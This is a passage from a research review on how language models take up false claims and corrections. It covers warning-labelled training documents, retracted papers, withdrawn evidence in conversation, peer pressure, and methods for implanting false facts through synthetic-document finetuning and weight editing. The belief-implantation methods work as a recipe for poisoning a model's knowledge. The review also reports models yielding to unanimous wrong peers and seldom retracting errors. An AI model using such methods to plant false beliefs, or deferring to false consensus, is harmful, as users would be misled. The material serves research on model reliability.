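The researchers trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into other text, and trained comparison models on corrected versions of the same posts or on neutral text. The experiment shows which parts of a false story last, but not how well a retraction works, because no correction followed the false posts.

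They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The models stated arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, in 3 after the corrected posts and in 1 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the false figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 133 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15.

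When the researchers asked how many people the police had charged, the false answer of 183 also became less common during training, falling from 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint to 3 of 48 at the end. But many of these replies had become 133, which is still far too high. The researchers compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true count of 24. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

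Much of this error was unrelated to the false posts. Models trained on neutral text, which never saw those posts, made 68 wrong decisions out of 96, often because they too answered 133. Compared with this baseline, the false posts account for 18 additional wrong decisions out of 96, or about 19 percentage points.

To find out which part of the posts taught the arson story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages described arrests for arson, 58% of answers asserted such arrests with the correct number, 24, and 67% did with 183. When the passages described charges over alleged deliberate fires, no answers asserted arrests for arson with either number. Correcting only the number would therefore not have removed the story.

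When the prompt correctly explained the legal categories, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts claimed that there were arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong count.

### Training on documents that carry a warning

The capital models were trained on the falsehood first and the truth later. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) put a claim and its denial in the same document. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated thousands of varied documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it.

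They finetuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, separately on each claim. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that treat the claim as true across 50 questions, which included open questions, sentences with a gap to fill and checks on whether the model was only repeating the claim. These are the average rates:

| What the model had read | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
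| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings and the true answer, in training | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |

The documents raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points without warnings and by 86.1 with them, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the effect. Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The researchers found the same effect in GPT-4.1, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller Qwen model. Labels that called the story fiction, or gave it a 3% chance of being true, also failed. In the smaller Qwen model, the belief rate rose from 12% to more than 97% with every label they tried.

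The last row of the table shows that the model can understand the warnings, because it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. The warnings lost their effect only when the model was trained on the documents.

Supplying the true answer helped much more than a warning alone, just as a replacement explanation did for readers of the fire story. In the Sheeran case, the documents also stated that Noah Lyles had won the race. But the belief rate was still 39.9%, compared with 2.5% for the untrained model, and it remained highest for the more plausible claims.

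The most effective change was to put the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold." Mayne and colleagues tested this on two claims and found belief rates of 0% and 7%. The wording of the denial may not be the only reason for these low rates, because they had to generate new documents. The new documents discuss the claim as a myth, while the earlier ones tell the story as if it had happened and deny it only in the added sentences.

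The 7% came from the claim that an invented man called Brennan Holloway is a dentist. The finetuned model's open answers contradicted this claim, but it still filled gaps in sentences with "dentist." Mayne and colleagues think that repeated training on statements that Holloway is not a dentist links his name with dentistry. When they stopped the model from learning to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

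Negation Neglect differs from continued influence, in which people remember a correction but still use the false claim. The finetuned models gave the false claim even in answer to direct questions, so they had not learned the correction.

### Why the warnings have so little effect

Mayne and colleagues argue that training is biased toward solutions in which the claim is true. They tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first finetuned a model on both documents with repeated warnings and 150 questions with answers that denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents and still denied the claim. When they then removed the questions and answers and continued training on the documents alone, the belief rate rose quickly.

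The model's prediction error (loss) on new documents of this kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12 whether or not the training included the denials. A model can therefore learn the documents without treating the claim as true, but it doesn't stay that way under ordinary training. The researchers don't explain where the bias comes from.

In a short experiment outside the paper, the researchers put a paragraph describing the claim before each document but did not train the model to predict that paragraph. The model didn't adopt the claim at all, although it still trained on the whole document. Perhaps a model can predict the document without storing the claim in its weights when the claim is already in its context.

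Some readers objected that the effect can't apply to all training, because language models know that Harry Potter is fictional. The researchers answered that many documents plainly describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model doesn't have to learn that it is fictional from labels attached to the story. They also mentioned an unpublished test in which half of the documents supported a claim and the other half denied it within the sentence. The belief rate for the most far-fetched claims ended up near zero.

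Others suspected that the results were due to the finetuning method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The results were stable when Mayne and colleagues varied the number of added weights, but they didn't train a whole network. They think the models' training data may have contained too few documents with such warnings for the models to learn what the warnings mean. Their small-scale attempts to teach this had mixed or negative results.

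The size of the effect may also depend on the amount of training. Ivanov pointed out that when the documents had repeated warnings, the effect was weaker after fewer training steps, and expected somewhat smaller effects in replications.

The post *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* describes Negation Neglect as a failure to learn a condition, in which the model behaves as if it had trained on the same text without the disclaimer. The post compares this with inoculation prompting, where developers tell a model during training that cheating on a task is allowed, hoping that it won't cheat later without that permission. Inoculation prompting usually works fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with disclaimers having almost no effect. One suggested explanation is that such labels limit how far the training spreads to other behavior, but not how well the model learns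 the labeled content.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a related problem in two base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate true from false statements. When the base models processed negated statements about cities and countries, the probe's output reflected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. Later training corrected the models' answers. This fits the idea that models learn an association more easily than its denial. But these denials were within a sentence, and the models in *Negation Neglect* mostly learned denials of that kind, so the result doesn't explain why separate warnings failed.

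Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found the same neglect in a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and tried to overcome it by changing the training process instead of the text. Goggles is a set of small networks that alter the gradients during finetuning. Penman trained these networks to push a model toward the answers it would give if a prompt told it that the material was fictional. They could then do the same for documents they had never processed, without any warnings in the text. The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the claims as false:

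| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with warnings | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Documents without warnings, with Goggles | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

The warnings again made almost no difference except in the dentist case, where the figure for documents without warnings varied widely between runs. For the Sheeran and dentist claims, the judging also counted indirect acceptance. For example, an answer that listed Sheeran among the medalists counted as accepting the claim, even if it didn't repeat that he had won.

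The Goggles results suggest that a model can learn both what a document describes and that the document is false. With ordinary finetuning, the training signal from the warnings is apparently too weak for this. Goggles took about 190 GPU hours to train for one model and one kind of label, and it stopped working if the later finetuning used a lower learning rate than the one Goggles was trained with. A simpler method worked about as well for the Sheeran and dentist claims. It trained the model directly on answers from a copy that had been told the story was fictional, but it needed new questions and answers for each claim.

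### Retracted papers and ChatGPT

Retracted scientific papers are a natural way to check for the same problem in a deployed system, because journals usually leave them online with a notice attached, much like the documents in *Negation Neglect*.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) collected 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or corrected, or that had raised serious concerns. In September 2024, they gave the titles and abstracts to GPT-4o-mini, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and asked it 30 times to rate each paper's quality. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On a scale where 3 means internationally excellent and 4 means world leading, 73% of the papers averaged between 3 and 4.

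The team didn't ask directly whether a paper had been retracted. Thelwall's reason was that ordinary users wouldn't ask this, Khedkar reports in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

In a second test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 1.1% called it false. One claim the model accepted was about the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil behind it was forged, and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

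These results can't show whether the model learned of the retractions but didn't use them, or never learned of them. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included a given notice. The data may have included only copies of a paper from before the retraction, or news reports that repeated the finding. It may also have included the notice without the model learning to link it to the paper's title and abstract. Only three of the 61 retractions came after the model's training data ended, so the training cutoff explains little of the results.

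The second test also lacks a baseline from a model that never read the retracted paper. Such a model might still accept a plausible claim about pollinators or green coffee, and a retracted claim may still be true.

For two papers, the database had the retraction notice in place of the abstract, and the team submitted these entries to the model before noticing the mistake. The model gave them average scores of 1.01 and 1.13. This suggests that a notice in the prompt can have a large effect, but the evidence is weak because there were only two papers and the model had no real abstracts to judge.

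In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models directly whether journals had retracted 161 well-known papers, a question the earlier study had left out. The models worked from the titles and abstracts, without web access. All the retractions occurred at least nine months before the models' training data ended, but the models identified only 12% to 18% of them.

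The models had evidently learned some information about retractions. They wrongly reported a retraction for only about 0.1% of unretracted papers, and all three identified the same 14 retracted papers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. But the reasons they gave for a retraction were often wrong. Many of the mistaken answers stated that the provided text gave no sign of a retraction, so the models may have relied on the prompt alone rather than on what they had learned in training.

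For most of these 161 papers, the models hadn't learned the correction, so any use of the retracted claims wouldn't count as continued influence. But Thelwall didn't test GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the earlier study, so the result doesn't show what that model had learned.

Mayne and colleagues describe rough early tests whose results came closer to the pattern in people. In some cases, a model repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the topic, but correctly reported the retraction when asked about the study itself. The researchers didn't pursue these tests because the models could have learned the findings from copies of the paper without a retraction notice. They suggest looking for a cleaner example in the training data of OLMo, an open model, because that data is public and researchers could check whether every copy of a paper in it carried the notice.

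## Retractions given to models in conversation

A retraction given in conversation is closer to the fire story than an edit or further training is. The model processes a claim and then its withdrawal, as a reader does, and the model's weights stay the same. Both statements remain in its context (the text it works from), so the retraction is still available when the model answers.

Searches turned up no study that runs the warehouse-fire procedure on language models. Such a study would need the same groups as the human experiments that Connor Desai and Reimers describe, including one that never gets the claim.

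The fire story is invented, which might also matter. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate toward a number just seen. On an index where 0 means no influence and 1 means repeating the number, the model's median was 0 for general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 for invented quantities. The figure for people is about 0.49. A claim in an invented story may therefore influence a model more than a claim about something it knows. But using a number is reasonable when it is the only relevant one in the prompt.

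### Withdrawing the reason for an answer

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, withdrew the reason for a model's answer and then repeated the question. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score.

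In a matched version of the task, B swaps scores with another candidate. If A now has 9 and B has 7, the answer should change from B to A after the withdrawal.

Withdrawing a statement removes it from the evidence, whereas denying it asserts that it is false. If a user withdraws part R of the original evidence E₀, the right answer is the one that follows from the remaining evidence, E₁ = E₀ \ R. This may or may not match the model's first answer, so a model that always repeats that answer, or always abandons it, will fail in some cases.

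Ten open models answered almost every question correctly before the retraction. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same.

This is the opposite of continued influence, which in this task would mean choosing B after B has lost its priority and doesn't have the highest score. On average, at most 6.9% of answers could be errors of that kind. The models much more often dropped B when the scores still supported it.

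The 93.1% may also overstate the models' ability. A model that treats the withdrawal as removing B from the contest will pick the best of the other two candidates, which is always right when the answer should change and always wrong when it should stay. OLMo-3-7B came very close to this pattern, answering correctly 98.9% of the time when the answer should change and 0.2% of the time when it should stay.

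Some of the models' written explanations show the same mistake. In one example, candidate S had priority and the highest score, 837. After the user withdrew the priority, two Gemma models chose X, giving as the reason that X had "the highest score at 774".

When the models wrote a short explanation before answering, their average accuracy rose from 46.7% to 74.5% in cases where the answer should stay the same, and hardly changed in cases where the answer should change. Seven of the ten models now kept the right answer at least 86% of the time, while OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B still did so less than 14% of the time.

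With explanations, Gemma-3-4B had the reverse problem. It was right 97.5% of the time when the answer should stay the same but only 43.2% of the time when it should change, which suggests that it often stuck with B.

### Other tasks, instructions and training

Park and colleagues adapted three existing benchmarks in the same way. bAbI asks where a person is after a series of reported movements. FOLIO and ProofWriter ask whether a statement follows from a set of premises. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

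| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with explanation | Should change, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

In one FOLIO example, the premises are that every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat, and Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the premise about Anna should not affect the conclusion that Milo is an animal. When a withdrawal should change the answer in FOLIO, the new answer is always "Unknown", so a model that answers "Unknown" after every withdrawal would get all of these cases right without reasoning.

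The bAbI results allow for more continued influence. Suppose the reports state that Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden. If the user withdraws the report about the garden, the right answer is the kitchen. Without explanations, the models gave the right answer in only 56.4% of such cases. Some of the wrong answers may still have placed Mary in the garden, but Park and colleagues don't count these separately.

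Instructions to reconsider had little effect. For example, Park and colleagues told five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence and keep the previous answer if it was still supported. Across the four tasks, such instructions raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the answer should not change, while general advice to be careful and accurate raised it by 1.4 points.

Finetuning worked much better. After training on examples of the priority task, all five models kept the right answer at least 98.8% of the time. Training on each of the other tasks raised accuracy on that task by 32 to 53 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. But models trained only on the priority task improved by only 2 to 6 points on the others, and Llama-3.1-8B got 10.8 points worse on FOLIO. The models may have learned the pattern of each task more than a general way to reassess evidence.

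### Corrected content that still has an effect

The closest match to continued influence is a short experiment by Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*. Ding gives the model a text such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measures how likely it is to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on" with Thursday rather than Monday. In the comparison text, the first sentence puts a dinner on Thursday instead, so the word still appears but the claim that the meeting is on Thursday does not.

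In eight of nine models, the corrected claim raised the odds of Thursday relative to Monday by a factor of about 1.8 to 10 over the comparison text (0.6 to 2.3 in log-odds). This needn't change the model's answer. If the odds in the comparison text were 1 to 1,000, they would rise to at most about 1 to 100, and the model would still almost always answer Monday.

Ding argues that a correction changes what the model computes afterwards but leaves the internal states from the original claim in place. Ding blocked attention between parts of the text to find out how the old value reached the answer. It came directly from the original statement in three models and through later positions in the text, including the correction itself, in the other six.

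A wrong solution can still affect a model's reasoning after a user has labeled it as wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models hard problems along with another model's failed attempt, and compared the results with a baseline of the same models given only the problems. In the main tests, they told the models to check the attempt but not that it was wrong, and accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. In a further test, they told the models that the attempt was incorrect and warned them against copying its answer, but accuracy was still well below the baseline on most benchmarks.

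Cheng and colleagues tested whether the new solutions resembled the failed ones using the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, and two solutions are more similar when fewer changes are needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a failed draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one, even when the prompt labeled the draft as wrong.

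Some of this similarity may be harmless, because a failed attempt can contain useful steps. The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence of a problem, and it occurred in some models even when they had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those cases, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was still far below the baseline, while the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft.

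### False input that nobody withdraws

Other studies test whether a model will correct a false claim in the user's prompt. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the user asks a math question and adds plausible but wrong equations. The researchers measured accuracy only on questions a model had answered correctly without those equations, so it should have known enough to correct them.

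Even with an instruction to correct false input, the output contained an accurate correction in only 48.25% of cases. In another 34.75%, the attempted correction left errors or added new ones, and the remaining 17% contained no attempted correction. In a separate check, the output followed the false equations 31% of the time. Without the instruction, it followed them 41.75% of the time and contained accurate corrections in only 9.75% of cases.

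Results varied greatly between models. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini attempted a correction in 94.25% of cases. Llama-3.2-1B did so in 51.5%, but nearly all of its corrections were wrong, and its final answers were less accurate than without the instruction.

When Feng and colleagues inserted an accurate correction into the output of small Llama models, it helped most within the first tenth of the reasoning steps. They then finetuned GPT-4o-mini to correct errors in its first step. With the false equations in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 85.6% originally to 88.2% with the instruction alone and 95.7% with both the instruction and finetuning.

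These figures show how readily models use false input, which is a reason to expect that a vague or general correction won't be enough. They don't measure continued influence, because nobody withdraws the equations.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. In the comparison condition, where three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7% in the comparison condition.

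The increase was therefore 47.3 points for harmful changes and 18.8 for helpful ones. But the comparison condition already favored the right answer, which left less room for correct peers to help. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when all the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when all the peers were right, so it followed a unanimous group almost every time. In Mistral-7B, helpful changes increased more than harmful ones.

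Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons for their answers. They link the lack of reasons to earlier findings that correcting people without an explanation often fails to change their false beliefs.

When six peers gave wrong answers, asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept a right answer. A final request to reconsider had a similar effect, because the models often went back to their first answer whether it was right or wrong.

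### When a model takes back its own answer

Models rarely withdraw a wrong answer that nobody has challenged. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked models, for example, to name a politician born in New York City. They selected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton, that the model could recognize as wrong when asked separately where the person was born, and let the model continue writing after its answer. Llama-3.1-8B took back 25.8% of its wrong answers to questions of this kind, and two other models 11% to 13%.

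A probe trained on other questions helped explain why. It estimated from a model's internal activity whether the model was treating its answer as correct. This estimate was much better at predicting whether the model would retract the answer than whether the answer was right. When the model gave Clinton's name, its knowledge of where she was born apparently did not affect its internal state.

Yang and Jia then changed that state directly. Shifting it toward "incorrect" made the models take back more than 70% of their answers, while shifting it toward "correct" reduced the share to almost zero. The tests included both right and wrong answers, so the shift made models more willing to retract without making them better at recognizing errors. Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of its wrong answers that it took back from 25.8% to 84.5%, and the probe's estimates then matched the facts more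 closely.

These tests left out reasoning models, which Yang and Jia note often take back their answers as they work.

### What decides whether a claim persists

The studies use such different tasks that comparisons between them are only suggestive. The same model could also show both persisting influence and excessive retraction, since an old value's probability may stay slightly raised even if the model no longer gives it as an answer.

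*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that the same false answer influenced models more when it came from a more credible source, and that the user was not the most influential source. When the user reported that a lookup tool had returned the answer, most models were nearly as likely to accept it as when they got it from the tool themselves. Qu and colleagues found that models moved toward the answer supported by peers with titles such as "research director", whether it was right or wrong.

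In the priority task, the user supplies all the facts, including who has priority, so the model has no reason to doubt the withdrawal. This could help explain why the models so rarely kept relying on the withdrawn claim. However, none of these experiments kept the original claim the same and varied who retracted it, as the waterworks experiment did with people.

How much a replacement helps is less clear. Ding's corrections gave a new day for the meeting, but the old day still had some influence. Accuracy fell when drafts were labeled as failed without a right answer being given. In the priority task, the model can work out a replacement from the scores, which may make B easier to discard. None of these studies compares retracting the same claim with and without a replacement.

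A model can still yield to outside pressure after it has answered. The models in the peer experiment had all answered before they saw the others' answers, and the source effects in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also appeared when the model answered first. The earlier answer doesn't seem to explain the errors in the priority task. When Park and colleagues stopped the last position in the prompt from drawing on that answer, accuracy in cases where the answer should stay rose by only 0.9 points. This is a rough test, since the answer could still affect the result through other positions.

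Larger models often do better, but not always. In the priority task, Qwen3-32B kept the right answer 97.8% of the time, but Qwen3-14B kept it 17.1% of the time, less often than the smaller Qwen3-4B (29.2%). Llama-3.1-8B kept it 91.1% of the time.

In two studies, the strongest models were less affected by misleading material in their context than weaker models were. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave models the original source material, then tested them against sustained misleading pushback and a fabricated source. Frontier models resisted in 90% to 100% of trials, while a model with eight billion parameters resisted in at most 27%. In the competition math tests by Cheng and colleagues, an unlabeled failed draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 27 to 38 points, but never lowered GPT-5's or Gemini 3 Pro's by more than 6.3.

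## Comparisons of ways to deliver a correction

A model can learn to give a new answer to a direct question without using the new fact anywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of implanting the same facts to find out which ones also lead a model to use the facts elsewhere. The implanted facts are all false, as in most tests of editing, so the facts they replace are true.

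### Belief depth

They call their measure belief depth. An implanted fact scores higher the more a model treats it like the facts from its original training, in three respects:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks that are only indirectly related to it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when it reasons for longer or when someone argues against it.
- Internal representation: the model's internal activity for the implanted claim resembles its activity for true statements.

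A fact should be harder to implant if it conflicts with more of what the model has already learned, so they sorted 24 false facts into four classes:

| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None in the training data |
| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Contradicts reports in the training data, but no basic knowledge |
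| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but is technically wrong |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with background and consequences. These paragraphs settle some questions that a one-line edit leaves open. For example, they can specify whether a year on Earth has a different length under an inverse cube law of gravity.

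They then gave each fact to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) and used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one into the model. For synthetic document finetuning, they had a model come up with document types, such as news articles and textbooks, then write and revise 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (word pieces) each. They finetuned Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

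### From oven code to maintenance budgets

One of the false facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven, answer a question about temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few assumptions) of a bakery's maintenance budget. Ovens that run hotter may wear out sooner, so the false fact should affect the estimate even though the question doesn't mention it.

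Another model judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers excluded unclear answers. A low score therefore means the tested model mostly reasoned from the old fact, which a low portability score can't establish.

Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the false facts in all three kinds of task, except for egregious facts in practical tasks such as coding. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. Training on the documents could also change answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

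High scores are less informative for events after the training cutoff. The researchers chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so even before editing, the model often gave answers that fit the false version.

### Challenges and longer reasoning

The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the false facts. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find errors in a text that supported the false fact. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns and point out contradictions.

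Prompted models often gave up the false fact when they were given arguments against it, and AlphaEdit also did poorly. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the false fact unless it was egregiously false, and sometimes defended it with details from the documents. A model does well on these tests if it holds on to a falsehood against good arguments. A true correction would probably face weaker arguments, so prompting might hold up better with real corrections.

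Longer reasoning didn't help the model recover the true facts much either. The researchers used synthetic documents to implant six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason critically for up to 1,200 tokens. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning. In the examples from Ren and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning led models away from edits to their weights.

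### What the probes found

To compare internal representations, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. They applied it to each implanted claim and to the true claim it contradicted. In both prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the true one as false, again except for the most egregious facts. But prompted models often stopped asserting the same facts when challenged, so passing this probe doesn't mean that a fact will hold up under challenge.

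A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted. The researchers trained probes to separate true from false claims on 59 topics and tested each one on a topic it was not trained on. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. But among the falsehoods implanted with synthetic documents, they missed every false event dated after the training cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

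A probe that detects an implanted fact may be picking up a trace left by the wording of the synthetic documents rather than falsehood. Those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did.

### Why AlphaEdit had trouble with these facts

AlphaEdit links the model's internal state at the end of a subject's name to a new object, which suits a fact like the capital of France. It is much harder to apply to a claim like "Kansas voters passed an abortion amendment by 52%-48% in 2022". A shorter version, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", doesn't identify the amendment, while a longer one mixes the rest of the sentence into the internal state meant to represent the subject.

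Using many rewordings of each claim in the edits didn't consistently help. AlphaEdit therefore failed partly because it was used on long, connected stories, and it might have performed closer to the other methods on single facts.

### What the documents need to contain

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out why they worked. In one experiment, they generated 40,000 documents each time but changed how many different prompts they used. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the original description. Greater variety hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related tasks.

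They think varied documents force the model to connect the fact with more of its existing knowledge. Varied documents may also state more of the fact's consequences, including some close to the test questions, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The researchers also took documents that contradicted the description in places, stated the fact vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had a model revise them with a different aim each time. Removing contradictions and stating the fact more directly both helped a lot, while making the documents look more realistic helped much less.

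Results were about the same whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered some scores, but the change also made the documents more generic.

These results make sense because finetuning trains a model to predict the text, and a sentence that states the new fact trains it in much the same way whether or not the source looks credible. A sentence that contradicts the new fact trains the model toward the old one. This may also help explain why denials within a sentence worked in *Negation Neglect* but separate warnings didn't.

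The model typically began to adopt a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set worked about as well as using 40,000 different documents. For one egregious fact, cutting the number of different documents to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same lowered the belief rate from 80% to 50%.

Training on many documents about one topic can make a model bring it up where it doesn't belong. Mixing in web pages reduced this problem, and so did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict.

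### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Training on the documents had taught the model to use the new law without removing what it had learned about the old one.

To predict which facts would be hard to implant, Slocum and colleagues gave the unedited model a choice between the true and false versions of each fact and measured the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted the results less well.

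A likely reason egregious facts are fragile is that a model learns the law of gravity along with many related things, such as planetary orbits and worked physics problems. The documents may leave most of this knowledge unchanged, so the model can still work out the true law. A false claim about a golfer's career has far fewer connections to other knowledge. The study didn't test this explanation directly, and the 24 facts differ in other ways too.

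Fragility may be less of a problem for real corrections, because a true statement usually fits the rest of what a model has learned. But a misconception repeated in many training documents could be as hard to edit out of a model as the law of gravity.

### Training a model to use facts in its prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training a single model, Qwen3-8B, to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and trained the model on each document, with the fact it was about in that part of the prompt. They then used the same part of the prompt for facts that the model had never been trained on.

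On simple questions about these new facts, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. An answer counted as belief only if it didn't name the prompt as the source. When the original model followed a fact, it almost always mentioned the prompt, so part of the increase comes from a change in how the model presents its answers. For a real correction, naming the source would be harmless and possibly helpful.

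The researchers also compared this model with models finetuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact. This model used the new facts nearly as often on questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, except for events after the training cutoff. It was less likely to stick to them when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

To check whether the model internally marked the false facts as false, researchers translated its internal activity into words as it answered. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" were much more common when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they were about as rare with false facts as with true ones. The trained model apparently wasn't marking the facts as false, although the lack of such words is only indirect evidence that it treated them as ordinary knowledge.

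### Practice questions

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, tried to get models to use a new fact in multi-hop questions. They first studied how unedited models answer two-step questions such as "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". The model works out the country (the intermediate answer) at the end of the phrase that describes it, then has to carry it to the end of the question, where later layers find the capital.

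The model answered some two-step questions incorrectly even though it could answer each step separately. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers detected the intermediate answer at the end of the question for 67.8% of the questions it answered correctly, but for only 17.7% in the worst group of failures. Manually copying the intermediate answer to that position often corrected the model's response.

Their method, also called CaKE, finetunes the model on the new fact together with practice questions that use it. Some of these rely on temporary, made-up properties. For example, a question may state that Japan is colored green and then ask for the capital of the green country. This gives the model practice in combining facts without using the actual test questions. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on false edits from MQuAKE, in percent:

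| Method | Single steps | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| Finetuning (LoRA) | 66.0 | 27.6 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 |

CaKE's lead over ordinary finetuning was smaller on a model with 70 billion parameters, where CaKE scored 65.4% and ordinary finetuning scored 53.2%. CaKE also trains on more text, so the table alone doesn't show that practice in reasoning caused its higher scores.

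### Editing only the reasoning circuit

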